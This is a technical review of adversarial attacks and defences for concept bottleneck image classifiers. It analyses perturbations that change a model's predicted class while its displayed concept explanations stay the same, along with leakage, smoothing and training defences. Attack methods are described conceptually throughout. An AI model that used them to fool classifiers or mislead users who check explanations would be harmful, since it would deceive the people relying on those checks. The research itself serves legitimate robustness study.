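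The success rates probably understate how many images are vulnerable. The attack ends in failure as soon as one concept reading flips, and Opsahl and Antun note that a version able to backtrack might do better. They wanted to show that such images exist and are easy to generate, not to build the strongest attack. Opsahl (2026) presented the attack again at a machine-learning conference, in *Hybrid Concept-based Models*, and again concluded that it raises questions about how interpretable these models are.

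But the CUB model predicted concepts poorly. For about half of the test images, it got at least 15 of the 112 concepts wrong, an error of at least 13%, while Koh and colleagues reported an average of about 3%. Opsahl and Antun consider this about as good as random guessing, since most concepts are absent from any given bird. The attack preserves the original concept readings, including the mistakes, so the 57.4% doesn't mean that the model gave a correct explanation with a wrong answer for over half of the images. We don't know how well the attack would work on a model with accurate concepts.

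### Leakage

A linear f responds to small changes in the scores even if they carry no useful information. Leakage makes the problem worse because relying on small changes then reduces the training loss.

Suppose that two equally common species have the same readings, but g tends to score the hooked bill at 0.95 for one and 0.75 for the other. The readings can't separate the species, but f can, using a score threshold of 0.85. An attacker who lowers the score from 0.87 to 0.83 then changes the predicted species, while the bill still reads as clearly present.

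*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as exactly this extra information:

leakage = H(y | c) - H(y | ĉ, c)

Here c stands for the present-or-absent concepts, ĉ for the scores and H for the remaining uncertainty about the class y. In the example, the present-or-absent concepts leave two equally likely species, which is one bit of uncertainty. The scores remove that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

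Concept scores can carry information about the image beyond the concepts they are named for. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses an experiment in which a model has to predict whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". Neither concept describes a 7 or an 8, yet the model can still be accurate, because g compresses the image into scores that keep some of its structure. For example, a 7 and an 8 can both score low on "is a 3" but at different levels, and f can learn to tell them apart.

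A model that predicts concepts accurately may still be vulnerable to this kind of attack. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps it predict the class "male". An attacker might then be able to change the predicted class by altering a few letters of the name in the image, even though those letters have nothing to do with the person's age.

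Indirect evidence suggests that the CUB model relied on leakage. When Opsahl and Antun trained models that rounded each concept score to 0 or 1 before passing it on, the pure bottleneck model became substantially less accurate, although its concept predictions were about as good. The unrounded model must therefore have got much of its accuracy from differences between scores that give the same reading. They didn't attack the rounded model or measure leakage, so we can't tell how much of the attack's 57.4% success rate is due to leakage.

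### Paths around the concepts

Some models give f a second input and compute the class as f(g(x), ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is a set of numbers extracted from the image that no concept describes. Developers usually add this side channel because the concepts don't contain enough information to predict the class well. Opsahl and Antun propose hybrid models that use a skip connection, which carries features from an earlier layer past the bottleneck.

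In a model like this, an attacker may not need to change the scores. Suppose the toy model adds a term 2u to the sum s, where u is a hidden number that equals 0 for the original photograph. If the attacker changes u to -0.9 and leaves the scores at (0.9, 0.8, 0.2), s falls from 1.6 to -0.2 and the model's answer changes from hawk to gull. A user who checks the scores would see no difference.

Opsahl and Antun did not attack their hybrid models, so there is no measured success rate for this path, but their accuracy results suggest that it matters. Rounding the concepts hardly affected the hybrid models' accuracy on CUB. On a version of ConceptShapes where the concepts carried no information about the class, the hybrids matched an ordinary network, so they can evidently learn to ignore the concepts when the skip connection is more useful.

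Researchers disagree about whether developers should try to remove leakage and side channels. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will often be too inaccurate to be useful. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, a bottleneck model trained to limit leakage reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers reached 73.3%, and its concept accuracy was almost the same.

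Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the model that a user changes when correcting a concept. To encourage this, training adds a task loss computed with true concept values in place of all the predicted ones. With this loss, the model with 500 extra numbers responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five inputs its label predictor weighted most heavily for each species were also in the low-leakage model's top five.

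These tests used ordinary images and honest corrections. The definition of benign leakage requires the extra numbers to carry all the information about the class that the concepts lack, but it doesn't limit how far a small perturbation can move those numbers. An attacker who can alter that information can change the class without touching a concept, so leakage can be benign for accuracy and correction and still be useful to an attacker. Espinosa Zarlenga's reply to the general complaint about leakage is that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than an equally partial one from an inaccurate model, which is reasonable when nobody is tampering with the images.

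### Passing only the readings to the label predictor

A developer can block this attack completely by giving f the readings instead of the scores. Let T be the function that turns each score into 1 if it is at least 0.5 and into 0 otherwise, so that the model computes f(T(g(x))). Suppose that an original image x and an altered image x′ have the same readings:

T(g(x)) = T(g(x′)).

Then f receives the same input both times. Since f is a fixed function, it gives the same output:

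f(T(g(x))) = f(T(g(x′))).

The class can't change unless at least one concept reading changes. This holds for any perturbation budget, even if the attacker replaces the whole image, and regardless of how much information g has about the class.

The proof assumes that f has no other input, so it fails for a model with a skip connection. It also assumes that the user sees every reading that f receives, with the same threshold. If the screen shows only the ten most important of 112 concepts, an attacker can flip one of the other 102.

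Thresholding doesn't make the class much harder to change. With the scores (0.6, 0.6, 0.4), a toy model that uses only readings computes s = 2 + 2 - 0 - 1.6 = 2.4, a much larger margin than the 0.4 from the exact scores. The attacker can still change the class by lowering the bill score to 0.49 and raising the tail score to 0.5. The readings become red wing and long tail, s drops to -0.6, and the class is "gull". This move is about 0.15 long, compared with 0.133 when f used the exact scores. The main difference is that two readings have now changed, which the user could notice.

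Thresholding also doesn't ensure that a reading means what its name suggests. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) warn in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage may persist even with present-or-absent concepts. If training lets the class influence g, the model could mark "red wing" as present for a species because this helps f, whatever the wing's colour. An attacker would have to flip a visible reading to exploit that, but the user might have trouble seeing why the reading was wrong.

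Thresholding the concept scores lowers accuracy, as the rounded CUB model showed. In principle, it needn't do so on that dataset, because a simple classifier that Opsahl and Antun trained on the true labels of all 112 concepts identified the species correctly every time. The drop in accuracy comes from g's mistakes. Scores of 0.45 and 0.05 both become "absent", so f can no longer distinguish a near miss from a confident answer. Better concept predictions would reduce the drop.

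If the concept list is incomplete, better concept predictions aren't enough, because two species with the same true readings will get the same class however good g is. The gap between 47.6% and 73.3% accuracy suggests how much a developer can lose by closing off the extra information with only 22 concepts. It doesn't measure the effect of thresholding itself, because the less accurate model still passed scores to f when classifying new images.

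Thresholding also makes training harder. The gradient through T is zero almost everywhere, so the task loss can't update g through ordinary backpropagation. The developer has to train f separately or use an approximate gradient.

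## Are concept bottleneck models easier or harder to fool than ordinary classifiers?

An attacker who only wants a wrong class doesn't need to control how the concepts change, so any perturbation that pushes the image across a class boundary will work, as with an ordinary classifier. Published comparisons of the two kinds of model have given mixed results. Bottleneck models resisted some small pixel changes better, but an ordinary network did better when all the models were trained on attacked images. In tests with generated images, the result depended on the attack, the dataset and the underlying network.

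The choice of measure also matters because the models start from different accuracies. On unaltered CUB photographs, Koh and colleagues' ordinary network was right 82.5% of the time and their sequential model 75.7%. If an attack lowered both to 40%, they would have equal accuracy under attack, but the sequential model would have kept a larger share of its correct predictions (53% against 48%).

### Small pixel changes

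The main evidence that bottlenecks are harder to fool comes from Rasheed and colleagues, who compared a sequential model, a joint model and an ordinary network on CUB and ConceptMNIST. All three have the same layers. For CUB, g is a large image network with 112 outputs, and f is one linear layer. The ordinary network also has a layer of 112 numbers, but it learns from the class labels alone, so those numbers have no assigned meaning. The comparison therefore tests the effect of training with concept labels, not the effect of passing the image through a narrow layer, which all three models do.

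An ordinary network and two concept bottleneck models, one trained sequentially and one jointly, were attacked with projected gradient descent at a range of budgets. On CUB, the ordinary network was the most accurate on unaltered images and at budgets from 0.0005 to 0.001. Above 0.001 the sequential model was the most accurate, and at 0.005 it led the joint model by 9.03 percentage points and the ordinary network by 10.7. On ConceptMNIST, the three models were about equally accurate on unaltered images. Once the budget passed 0.1, the sequential model led the joint model by 2.15 points and the ordinary network by 3.67.

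The attack budgets on CUB are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.005 is about 1.3 brightness levels, a sixth of the usual 8. The 10.7-point lead was measured under weak attacks and may not last as the budget grows.

Some of the lead could also come from a weakness in the attack. Projected gradient descent relies on the model's gradient, which can be misleading or vanish. If a model computes its concept scores with the usual S-shaped function, the curve is almost flat near 0 and 1, so a score of 0.999 barely responds to a small change in the image. The attack can then fail even though some small change would fool the model. Researchers call this gradient masking, and they usually test for it with attacks that don't use the gradient. Rasheed and colleagues describe no such test, and they used only projected gradient descent against the models that had no adversarial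 training.

In another experiment, they varied the number of concepts in ConceptMNIST, starting with the digit's identity and gradually adding others, such as whether the digit has a closed loop or looks heavier at the top. The ordinary network was the least accurate under attack throughout. The joint model did about as badly with up to three added concepts. With four, its accuracy rose sharply and overtook the sequential model's, then went up and down as more were added. They conclude that some concepts help more than others, but the erratic curve could also reflect chance differences between training runs.

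### After adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard defence against perturbations. The developer attacks the training images and trains the model to classify both the altered images and the originals correctly. Some versions also protect the concepts, but Rasheed and colleagues used the ordinary version.

Adversarial training reversed the order on CUB. The ordinary network was about 9 points ahead of the bottleneck models and was also more robust to attack budgets not used in training. On ConceptMNIST the ordinary network had a slight lead, although the joint model adapted better to larger budgets when trained with a budget of 0.05 or 0.1.

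They also tested the adversarially trained models against two attacks not used in training. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest overall change that causes a mistake. DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest class boundary, treating the boundary as straight. On CUB, the ordinary network did best against both. On ConceptMNIST, the joint model did best against Carlini–Wagner at every budget except 0.1, while the sequential model did best against DeepFool at budgets above 0.1.

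Their explanation is that an ordinary network can change any of its features when trained on attacked images, while a bottleneck model has to keep predicting a fixed set of concepts. The training procedure may be another reason. In sequential training, if attacked images were used only to train the label predictor f, the concept predictor g would have remained as easy to disturb as before. The paper doesn't specify which stage used them.

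A developer who expects attacks would probably use adversarial training, so the comparison after that training is more useful to them. In that comparison, the bottleneck models were easier to fool than ordinary classifiers on bird photographs.

### Why a bottleneck need not reduce the gradient

Rasheed and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect bottlenecks to be more robust. They measure a model's vulnerability by the length of its gradient, which is how steeply the output responds to changes in the input. For a bottleneck model with one concept and one pixel, the chain rule gives

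slope of f(g(x)) = (slope of f at g(x)) × (slope of g at x).

With many pixels and concepts, the slopes become matrices, but the gradient is still their product. They argue that both factors are small, because g discards irrelevant variation and f works on a compressed description, so the product must be smaller than the gradient of an ordinary network.

The chain rule does not determine the size of either factor. It also applies to the ordinary network in the experiments, which has the same two parts.

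A small example shows how the argument can fail. Suppose a photograph consists of two numbers: a, the darkness of the bird's body, and b, the darkness of a few pixels at the tip of its bill. A typical hawk has a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, and a typical gull has a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. The bottleneck model has one concept, "hooked bill", which it predicts from the tip:

c = 5(b - 0.4), then s = 2c - 1.

The class is "hawk" if s is above 0. The ordinary network has the same f, but it has learned to use the body:

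u = (a - 0.2) / 0.6, then s = 2u - 1.

Both models give the hawk a score of 1 and the gull a score of -1, so they are equally accurate and confident. But the slope of the bottleneck model is 2 × 5 = 10, while the slope of the ordinary network is 2 / 0.6, or about 3.3. To make the model classify the hawk as a gull, an attacker has to lower b by just over 0.1 for the bottleneck model and a by just over 0.3 for the ordinary network. The bottleneck model is three times easier to fool because it has filtered out the body completely.

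Whether a concept bottleneck model is harder to fool than an ordinary classifier depends on whether its concepts rely on features that are hard to alter. If the concept were "dark body" and the ordinary network had learned to use the bill, the bottleneck model would be three times harder to fool. Many of the bird concepts describe small details, such as beak shape, but nobody has measured whether that makes them easier to alter than the features an ordinary network learns.

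Sridhar's lower bound on the pixel change leads to the same conclusion. In the example, the hawk's concept score is 0.5 from the boundary, and g can magnify a change in its input by at most a factor L = 5. Dividing 0.5 by 5 gives the distance of 0.1. A concept layer raises this bound only if it reduces L or moves the concept vectors away from the class boundaries, and readable concepts don't guarantee either.

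The gradient's length alone is also a poor measure of vulnerability, because multiplying s by 10 makes the gradient ten times as long without changing any prediction. The example avoids this problem because both models give the same scores on the unaltered images.

Rasheed and colleagues add an argument from information theory. Let H(y | x) be the uncertainty about the class that remains once the image is known. They measure the effect of the concepts by

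ΔI = H(y | x, c) - H(y | x)

and take a negative value as a sign of a more reliable model. But g computes c from x, so anyone who knows the image can already work out the concepts. The two uncertainties are therefore equal, and ΔI is zero for every concept bottleneck model, robust or fragile.

### The label predictor matters too

The other factor in the chain rule is the slope of f, and a developer can choose an f that limits it. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) compares four concept-based models that differ mainly in how they predict a class from concepts. The concepts are attributes that can take several values, such as the colour of a traffic sign.

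One of the models, the neural probabilistic circuit, computes each class probability as a weighted average. For every combination of attribute values, it multiplies the probability g assigns to that combination by the probability of the class given that combination, then adds up the results. Chen and Zhao prove that an attack can't shift the class probabilities by more than it shifts the probabilities of the attribute combinations. A linear f has no such limit, because a large weight can turn a small change in a concept score into a large change in a class score.

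The improved model also tolerates some wrong attributes. Suppose a no-entry sign is red and round with a slash, and every other sign in the data differs from it in at least three attributes. If an attack makes the model predict blue instead of red, the combination (blue, round, slash) fits no known sign but is still closest to no-entry. The improved model adds the probability of such near misses to that of the closest class, much as an error-correcting code repairs a damaged message. If every pair of classes differs in at least d attributes, it can tolerate up to (d - 1) / 2 wrong attributes, rounded down.

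The test images each showed several handwritten digits, with each digit as an attribute and their sum as the class. All four models were about 99% accurate on unaltered images. The attack made g misread one digit at a time. With five digits and a budget of 0.11, the improved model stayed above 80% accuracy, while the original circuit fell below 40%. Both use the same trained g, so the difference comes entirely from how they use its output. On the digit tasks and a set of synthetic faces, a standard concept bottleneck model did worse than both at every budget.

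The digit images suit the improved model, because Chen and Zhao chose combinations so that any two classes differed in at least five of the five-digit attributes. On traffic signs, attacking one attribute also disturbed the others, and the advantage of both circuits shrank as the attack budget grew. All the attacks targeted attributes, so an attacker who targeted the class directly might do better. The main experiments don't include an ordinary network, but they show a gap of more than 40 points between two models with the same g, compared with 10.7 points between a bottleneck and an ordinary network on CUB. Although the tasks differ, a result for one bottleneck model clearly can't be assumed to hold for all of them.

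### Changing a picture through its generator

Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier papers seem to disagree because they used different kinds of change and measured different outputs. To compare these changes and outputs under the same conditions, Zhang's team altered images by changing the numbers a computer uses to draw them.

An image generator, written G here, turns a list of random numbers, the latent code z, into a picture. They inserted a concept layer halfway through G. The first half of G turns z into internal features, and an encoder turns those features into a pair of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". A decoder then turns the pairs back into features, from which the second half of G draws the picture. This allows two kinds of change:

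- **Latent noise** replaces z with z + δ, where the length of δ is at most ε. The picture changes gradually, in ways that need not match any concept.
- **Concept flips** pick τ concepts at random and swap the two numbers in each pair, so that "present" becomes "absent" or the reverse. The rest of the generator then draws the altered bird.

Both classifiers receive the finished picture. One is an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and the other is a post-hoc bottleneck, which adds a concept layer and a label predictor to the features of an already trained ResNet-50. For the birds, the study used only 15 of the 112 concepts. Generated pictures have no true label, so the study kept only those on which the two classifiers agreed and used the shared answer as the reference. The prediction flip rate is the share of pictures for which a classifier gives a different answer after the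 picture is changed.

| Change to the generated bird picture | Ordinary network | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, ε = 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Latent noise, ε = 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Latent noise, ε = 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| Latent noise, ε = 0.5 | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| Latent noise, ε = 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| 1 concept flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| 2 concepts flipped | 58.4% | 60.9% |
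| 5 concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 concepts flipped | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The bottleneck model's predictions changed more often than the ordinary network's in all nine tests, by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points. On RIVAL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes, both models' predictions rarely changed, even with ten of the 18 concepts flipped (6.2% for the ordinary network and 6.1% for the bottleneck model).

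To check whether chance could explain the differences on CUB, Zhang and colleagues repeated each test on five random sets of 200 pictures. Individually, all nine differences were statistically significant, with p-values from 0.004 to 0.025. But running nine tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. The Holm–Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight and so on. After the correction, only the difference for five flipped concepts was still significant, with a p-value of 0.032. The others ranged from 0.073 to 0.098.

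All nine differences go against the bottleneck model, so it probably has a small disadvantage on these pictures. The tests can't show that other bottleneck models would have the same disadvantage, because repeating them with new pictures doesn't account for random variation in training. The five sets may also share pictures, which would make the results look more consistent than results from independent sets.

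A changed answer isn't always a mistake, because flipping five of 15 concepts can produce a bird with a different wing, beak and breast, and a good classifier might be right to call it another species. The flip rate measures how sensitive a classifier is, and only some of that sensitivity would help an attacker fool it.

### Guarantees from randomized smoothing

Random changes don't reveal the worst case. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used randomized smoothing, a method that can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. The proof covers a new, smoothed classifier built from the original:

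1. Make many noisy versions of the input. They used 1,000 for each picture.
2. Let the original classifier vote on each version.
3. Take the class with the most votes as the answer.
4. Use the vote shares to calculate how far an attacker could move the input without changing the winner.

For latent noise, each number in z receives random noise from a bell curve with spread σ. Let p1 be the winner's share of the votes and p2 the runner-up's. The guaranteed distance, or certified radius, is

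R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p1) - Φ⁻¹(p2))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, a share of 0.9 becomes 1.28 and a share of 0.1 becomes -1.28. If σ is 0.1 and the votes split 90% to 10%, R is 0.05 × 2.56, or about 0.13. The guarantee works because moving z a short way gives a cloud of noisy versions that mostly overlaps with the original cloud, so only a limited share of the votes can change. A sample of 1,000 votes gives only an estimate of the true shares, so the calculation uses a cautious low value for p1 and a cautious high value for p2. The guarantee then holds with 95% confidence.

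On CUB, the ordinary network had the larger average radius at all four noise levels. At σ = 0.1, the radius was 0.103 for the ordinary network and 0.092 for the bottleneck model, and their smoothed versions gave the reference answer for 81.7% and 77.2% of the pictures, respectively. On RIVAL-10, the test was too easy to separate the two models. Both had an average radius of 0.246, which is close to the largest that 1,000 votes can certify, since even a unanimous vote would only establish that the winner's true share is above about 99%.

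For concept flips, the noise flips each concept with probability ρ. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and 95% of the votes are for "hawk" before an attacker flips the concept "red wing" in the original. Before the attack, the noise flipped this concept in 10% of the noisy versions. In the worst case, all the votes against "hawk" came from those versions, making up half of their votes. After the attack, versions with the same wing value make up 90% of the total, so the votes against "hawk" could rise to 45%, and "hawk" would still win. If "hawk" had started with 94%, the votes against it could rise to 54%, and its win would not be guaranteed.

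With this method, the average radius on the bird pictures was between 0.001 and 0.009 concepts for both models, so fewer than one picture in a hundred had a guarantee against even a single flip. At ρ = 0.05, the winning answer must get more than 97.4% of the votes for a guarantee. Few pictures can come close to that, because with 15 concepts, about 54% of the noisy versions have at least one flipped concept, and flipping just one changed more than 40% of the answers. On RIVAL-10, the average radius at ρ = 0.2 was about three concepts for both models.

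### A search for the worst change

Zhang and colleagues also attacked both classifiers with APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. The attack used gradients passed back through the classifier and the generator to alter either the latent code or the generator's concept numbers. The table shows the share of bird pictures for which the attack did not change the answer, with and without smoothing.

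| Target of the attack | Budget | Ordinary | Bottleneck | Ordinary, smoothed | Bottleneck, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 33.5% |
| Concept numbers | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% | 80.5% | 71% |
| Concept numbers | 0.03 | 44% | 41% | 58.5% | 55.5% |

The bottleneck model resisted latent attacks better than the ordinary network did, but concept attacks worse. Under random noise, however, the ordinary network was slightly more stable. This doesn't contradict the latent-attack result, because a model can be stable in most directions and still have one in which a small step changes the class. Gradient masking could also explain the difference between the two results, and no gradient-free attack ruled it out.

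All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test on 200 pictures. If so, the 3-point gap for the larger concept attack comes from just six pictures and is weaker evidence than the 15.5-point gap for the larger latent attack, which comes from 31. Zhang and colleagues call this a stress test, not a head-to-head comparison.

They take the concept results as a sign that a bottleneck gives attackers a new way to attack the model. But for both models, the attack altered the generator's concept layer, not the classifier's. At the larger budget, it changed more than half of the ordinary network's answers, even though that network has no concept layer. The results suggest that the bottleneck model is more sensitive to changes in a bird's visible attributes, which is a natural consequence of classifying by attributes.

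Smoothing improved the survival rate in every row. Without any attack, however, concept smoothing lowered the share of reference answers from 100% to 88.5% for the ordinary network and 82.5% for the bottleneck model.

### Similar classes and longer concept lists

Because the models behaved so differently on CUB and RIVAL-10, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the task was the cause. They added five or ten classes to RIVAL-10, either similar to the original ten or clearly different from them, and kept the same 18 concepts. Both models changed their answers more often when the added classes were similar. With ten similar classes and latent noise of 0.5, the ordinary network changed 9.9% of its answers and the bottleneck model changed 7.4%. The researchers conclude that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are hard to tell apart, as long as the developer chooses the concepts carefully.

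Their own test with DenseNet-161 in place of ResNet-50 undermines this advice. On the same ten similar classes with the same noise, the result was 9.1% for the ordinary network and 12.2% for the bottleneck model. The bottleneck model was also worse at every other noise level and for every number of flipped concepts. With ten flips, it changed 22.2% of its answers, compared with 14.1% for the ordinary network. CUB also has many similar classes, and the bottleneck model was slightly worse there even with ResNet-50.

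For the experiment on concept lists, they had a language model suggest 18 more concepts for RIVAL-10 and compared lists of 18, 27 and 36. With ten concepts flipped, the rates were:

| Concepts in the list | Ordinary network | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.79% | 5.74% |
| 27 | 9.42% | 9.29% |
| 36 | 2.65% | 3.11% |

The bottleneck model was slightly more stable than the ordinary network with 27 concepts and slightly less stable with 36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the list of 27 contained some redundant concepts that the model could lose without harm, while the longer list added correlated ones that made it less stable. But the difference at 27 is only 0.13 points, and each rate varied by almost a full point between sets of pictures. Both models' rates changed more from one list to the next, rising from about 6% to 9% and then falling to 3%. The ordinary network doesn't use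 concepts, so the cause must be the generator, whose concept layer changes with the list. Flipping ten concepts out of 36 also changes a smaller share of the description than flipping ten out of 18.

### Do the earlier papers contradict each other?

Zhang and colleagues present their results as reconciling Rasheed and colleagues, who found bottlenecks more robust, with Sinha and colleagues, who found them fragile. Zhang and colleagues are right that the two papers measured different things. Sinha and colleagues deliberately kept the class the same, so their success rates don't measure how easily it changes. A model's concepts can be easy to falsify even if its class is hard to change, so no new experiment is needed to reconcile the two findings.

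The generator experiments add evidence that the answer also depends on the kind of change and the task. They included no pixel attacks, so they don't explain the results on those. They also used only post-hoc bottlenecks, so they can't show why sequential training did better than joint training on CUB. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that photographs and bottleneck models trained end to end may behave differently.

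In experiments by Rasheed and colleagues, the ordinary network did better than the sequential model at the smallest perturbation budgets, worse at larger ones, and better again after adversarial training. They used the same measure, photographs and kind of perturbation throughout, so differences in what researchers measure can't explain these reversals. The first reversal may partly reflect the ordinary network's higher starting accuracy. The second suggests that the sequential model's advantage comes from how developers usually train ordinary networks, and that it can disappear when they train those networks to resist attacks.

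## Can training make the concept layer harder to attack?

Three published defences are meant to make a concept bottleneck more robust, and each works on a different part of the model. Robust concept learning trains the concept predictor g to give the same scores when an attacker alters the image, and it is the only one of the three meant to keep the explanation correct. SPECTRA trains the label predictor f so that the scores have to move farther before the class changes. The robust neural probabilistic circuit is designed to predict the right class even when an attacker falsifies some concepts.

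### Training on altered images

Sinha and colleagues proposed robust concept learning in the same paper as their erasure, introduction and confounding attacks. They blame the attacks' success on gaps in the training data. The photographs labelled "black wing" cover only some of the possible sizes and shapes of bird, so g has learned little about the cases in between, and an attacker can search there for errors. The defence fills some of these gaps with altered copies of the training images. An inner loop makes each copy x′ by repeating one step:

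x′ ← x′ + α × sign(∇ concept loss(g(x′), c))

This is projected gradient descent with the concept loss in place of the classification loss. It starts from the original image and changes the pixels, within a budget, to make the concept scores as wrong as it can. In the toy model, a hawk with labels (1, 1, 0) and scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.2) has a concept loss of about 0.55. If the loop finds an altered copy with scores (0.6, 0.45, 0.5), the loss rises to about 2.0.

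The outer step then adjusts the model to lower the sum

task loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ × concept loss(g(x), c) + μ × concept loss(g(x′), c).

The last term is new and trains g to assign the altered copy the same concepts as the original. Sinha and colleagues set its weight μ to 1.

They also changed the order of training, because their sequential models had resisted erasure better while their joint models had predicted the class better. In the first half of training, they trained only g, without the task loss. In the second half, they trained both parts together at a lower learning rate.

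To separate the two ideas, they trained some models with only the new schedule and others with only the altered images.

| Training | Erased, ConceptMNIST | Erased, CUB | Erased, OAI | Species error, CUB | Concept error, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% | 19% | 13% |
| Two-stage | 51% | 59% | 54% | 21% | 11% |
| Joint, with altered images | 22% | 32% | 5% | 27% | 19% |
| Two-stage, with altered images | 18% | 23% | 1% | 28% | 18% |

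The altered images account for most of the improvement. The schedule helps a little more, at almost no extra cost in accuracy.

The defence also reduced the damage from confounding. On CUB, the Jaccard similarity between the concepts before and after the attack rose from 0.20 to 0.54. For two sets of equal size, 0.54 means that the attack still replaced about 30% of the concepts. The inner loop may not prevent this because it raises the total error over all 112 concepts, while an attacker can concentrate on a few.

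For introduction attacks on CUB, the main results give a rate of 23% with the full defence, but a comparison of budgets in the appendix gives 7% at the same budget. The 7% figure fits the trend better, since the appendix gives 12% and 14% at larger budgets.

### The cost in accuracy

The defended model had a higher task error than the undefended model on all three datasets, although Sinha and colleagues describe the two models' errors as similar. They were similar for the handwritten digits, where the task error rose from 1% to 2% and the concept error stayed at 3%. On CUB, however, the defended model misidentified almost 50% more birds. On the X-rays, the typical error in the severity grade rose from 0.38 to 0.45, but the concept error fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.53.

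The defence made the concept readings more stable, but many of them were wrong. Its concept error on CUB was 18%, or about 20 wrong readings out of 112 in an average photograph, compared with about 15 for the undefended joint model. An 18% error is worse than it looks because most concepts are absent from any given bird, so even a model that always predicted "absent" would get most of the readings right.

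The erasure rates also leave out every image that the model misclassified. The defended bird model misclassified 28% of the photographs, compared with 19% for the undefended one.

The weights in the training loss may explain part of this drawback. On CUB, Sinha and colleagues gave the ordinary concept loss a weight of 0.001 in joint training, so the new term counted a thousand times as much. Adding it introduced altered images and also put more weight on concepts relative to classes. But a heavier concept loss alone can't explain the lower erasure rate, because g learned only from concepts in the sequential model and the erasure rate there was still 56%.

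### Two versions of the new loss

The text defines the new term as the concept loss on the altered image, but the pseudocode defines it as the task loss on that image, which compares f(g(x′)) with the class y.

The difference matters because the task loss doesn't require the concepts to stay the same. A model could fail to detect "hooked bill" in the altered photograph, still predict the class "hawk" and have a low loss, which is the outcome an erasure attacker wants.

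The pseudocode also fits badly with the two-stage schedule. In the first half of training, f still has its initial weights, which carry no information about birds. Using the task loss then would train g to output whatever scores those weights happen to map to the right species. The version in the text fits the stated aim and probably produced the results, but anyone reproducing the defence should test both.

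### Whether the attack was strong enough

A defence can lower an attack's success rate by removing the perturbations that work or by making them harder for that particular attack to find. To tell which has happened, a researcher has to design an attack tailored to the defended model. Many published defences for ordinary classifiers looked strong until researchers tested them with tailored attacks.

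Sinha and colleagues ran their attacks directly on the defended models, so the attacks used those models' gradients. But they don't describe adapting the attacks to the defence, and they list one group of settings for each dataset.

Those settings could favour the defended model. The erasure attack combines two terms, one that lowers the targeted concept and one that protects the class, and their sum determines the direction in which each pixel moves. If training flattens the concept scores, the concept term has a smaller slope, so the class term determines the direction for more of the pixels. The attack then mostly protects the class and does little to erase the concept. An attacker who knew about the defence would give the concept term more weight.

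The X-ray results are the most suspicious. When the budget doubled, the erasure rate stayed at 1% for the defended model but rose from 62% to 74% for the undefended one. Confounding changed the defended model's concept values by an average of 0.0019, about 300 times less than in the undefended joint model. With a large enough budget, an attacker could replace the image with another patient's X-ray that has the same grade but different findings, so the success rate should eventually rise steeply. The flat rate may mean that the defence is excellent at these budgets, or that the attack's search got stuck, for instance because of gradient masking.

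The CUB results look more natural, since the defended model's erasure rate rose from 23% to 31% and 36% as the stated budget grew from 0.2 to 0.5. However, the printed step sizes don't allow perturbations that large, so the budgets are uncertain.

Sinha and Zhang's 2025 survey still lists this defence as the remedy for attacks through the image. It also compares ten architectures and marks two as robust to perturbations. Both are concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a pair of vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". But the survey describes no attack on either architecture, so the marks are weak evidence of robustness.

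### A wider margin around each class

SPECTRA, the defence that Sridhar proposes, works on f. It uses the length D of the smallest class-changing move in concept space and adds a stability loss to training:

stability loss = -log(1 + D²)

The stability loss falls as the margin D grows, and it has no lower limit. Training minimises the sum of the concept loss, the task loss and ν times the stability loss, so a larger ν gives the margin more weight. Sridhar calculates D from the true concept labels, not from g's scores, so the stability loss changes only the weights of f. The concept predictor g is therefore not directly trained to resist altered images.

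Sridhar tested the method on 15 bird species with 312 concepts.

| Weight ν | Accuracy | Reported length of the smallest move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (undefended) | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 236 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49 million |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 37 million |

The abstract gives an increase in length from 0.46 to over 4,200 and an accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline, but no single model in the table achieved both. The model with a length of 4,250 lost 10.6 percentage points of accuracy. The model with Sridhar's recommended setting, ν = 0.083, lost about 2 points and had a length of 14.3.

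### Distances that can't be right

Two concept vectors also cannot be 4,250 apart. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so two vectors are farthest apart when every score is 0 in one and 1 in the other. With 312 concepts, that distance is √312, or about 17.7.

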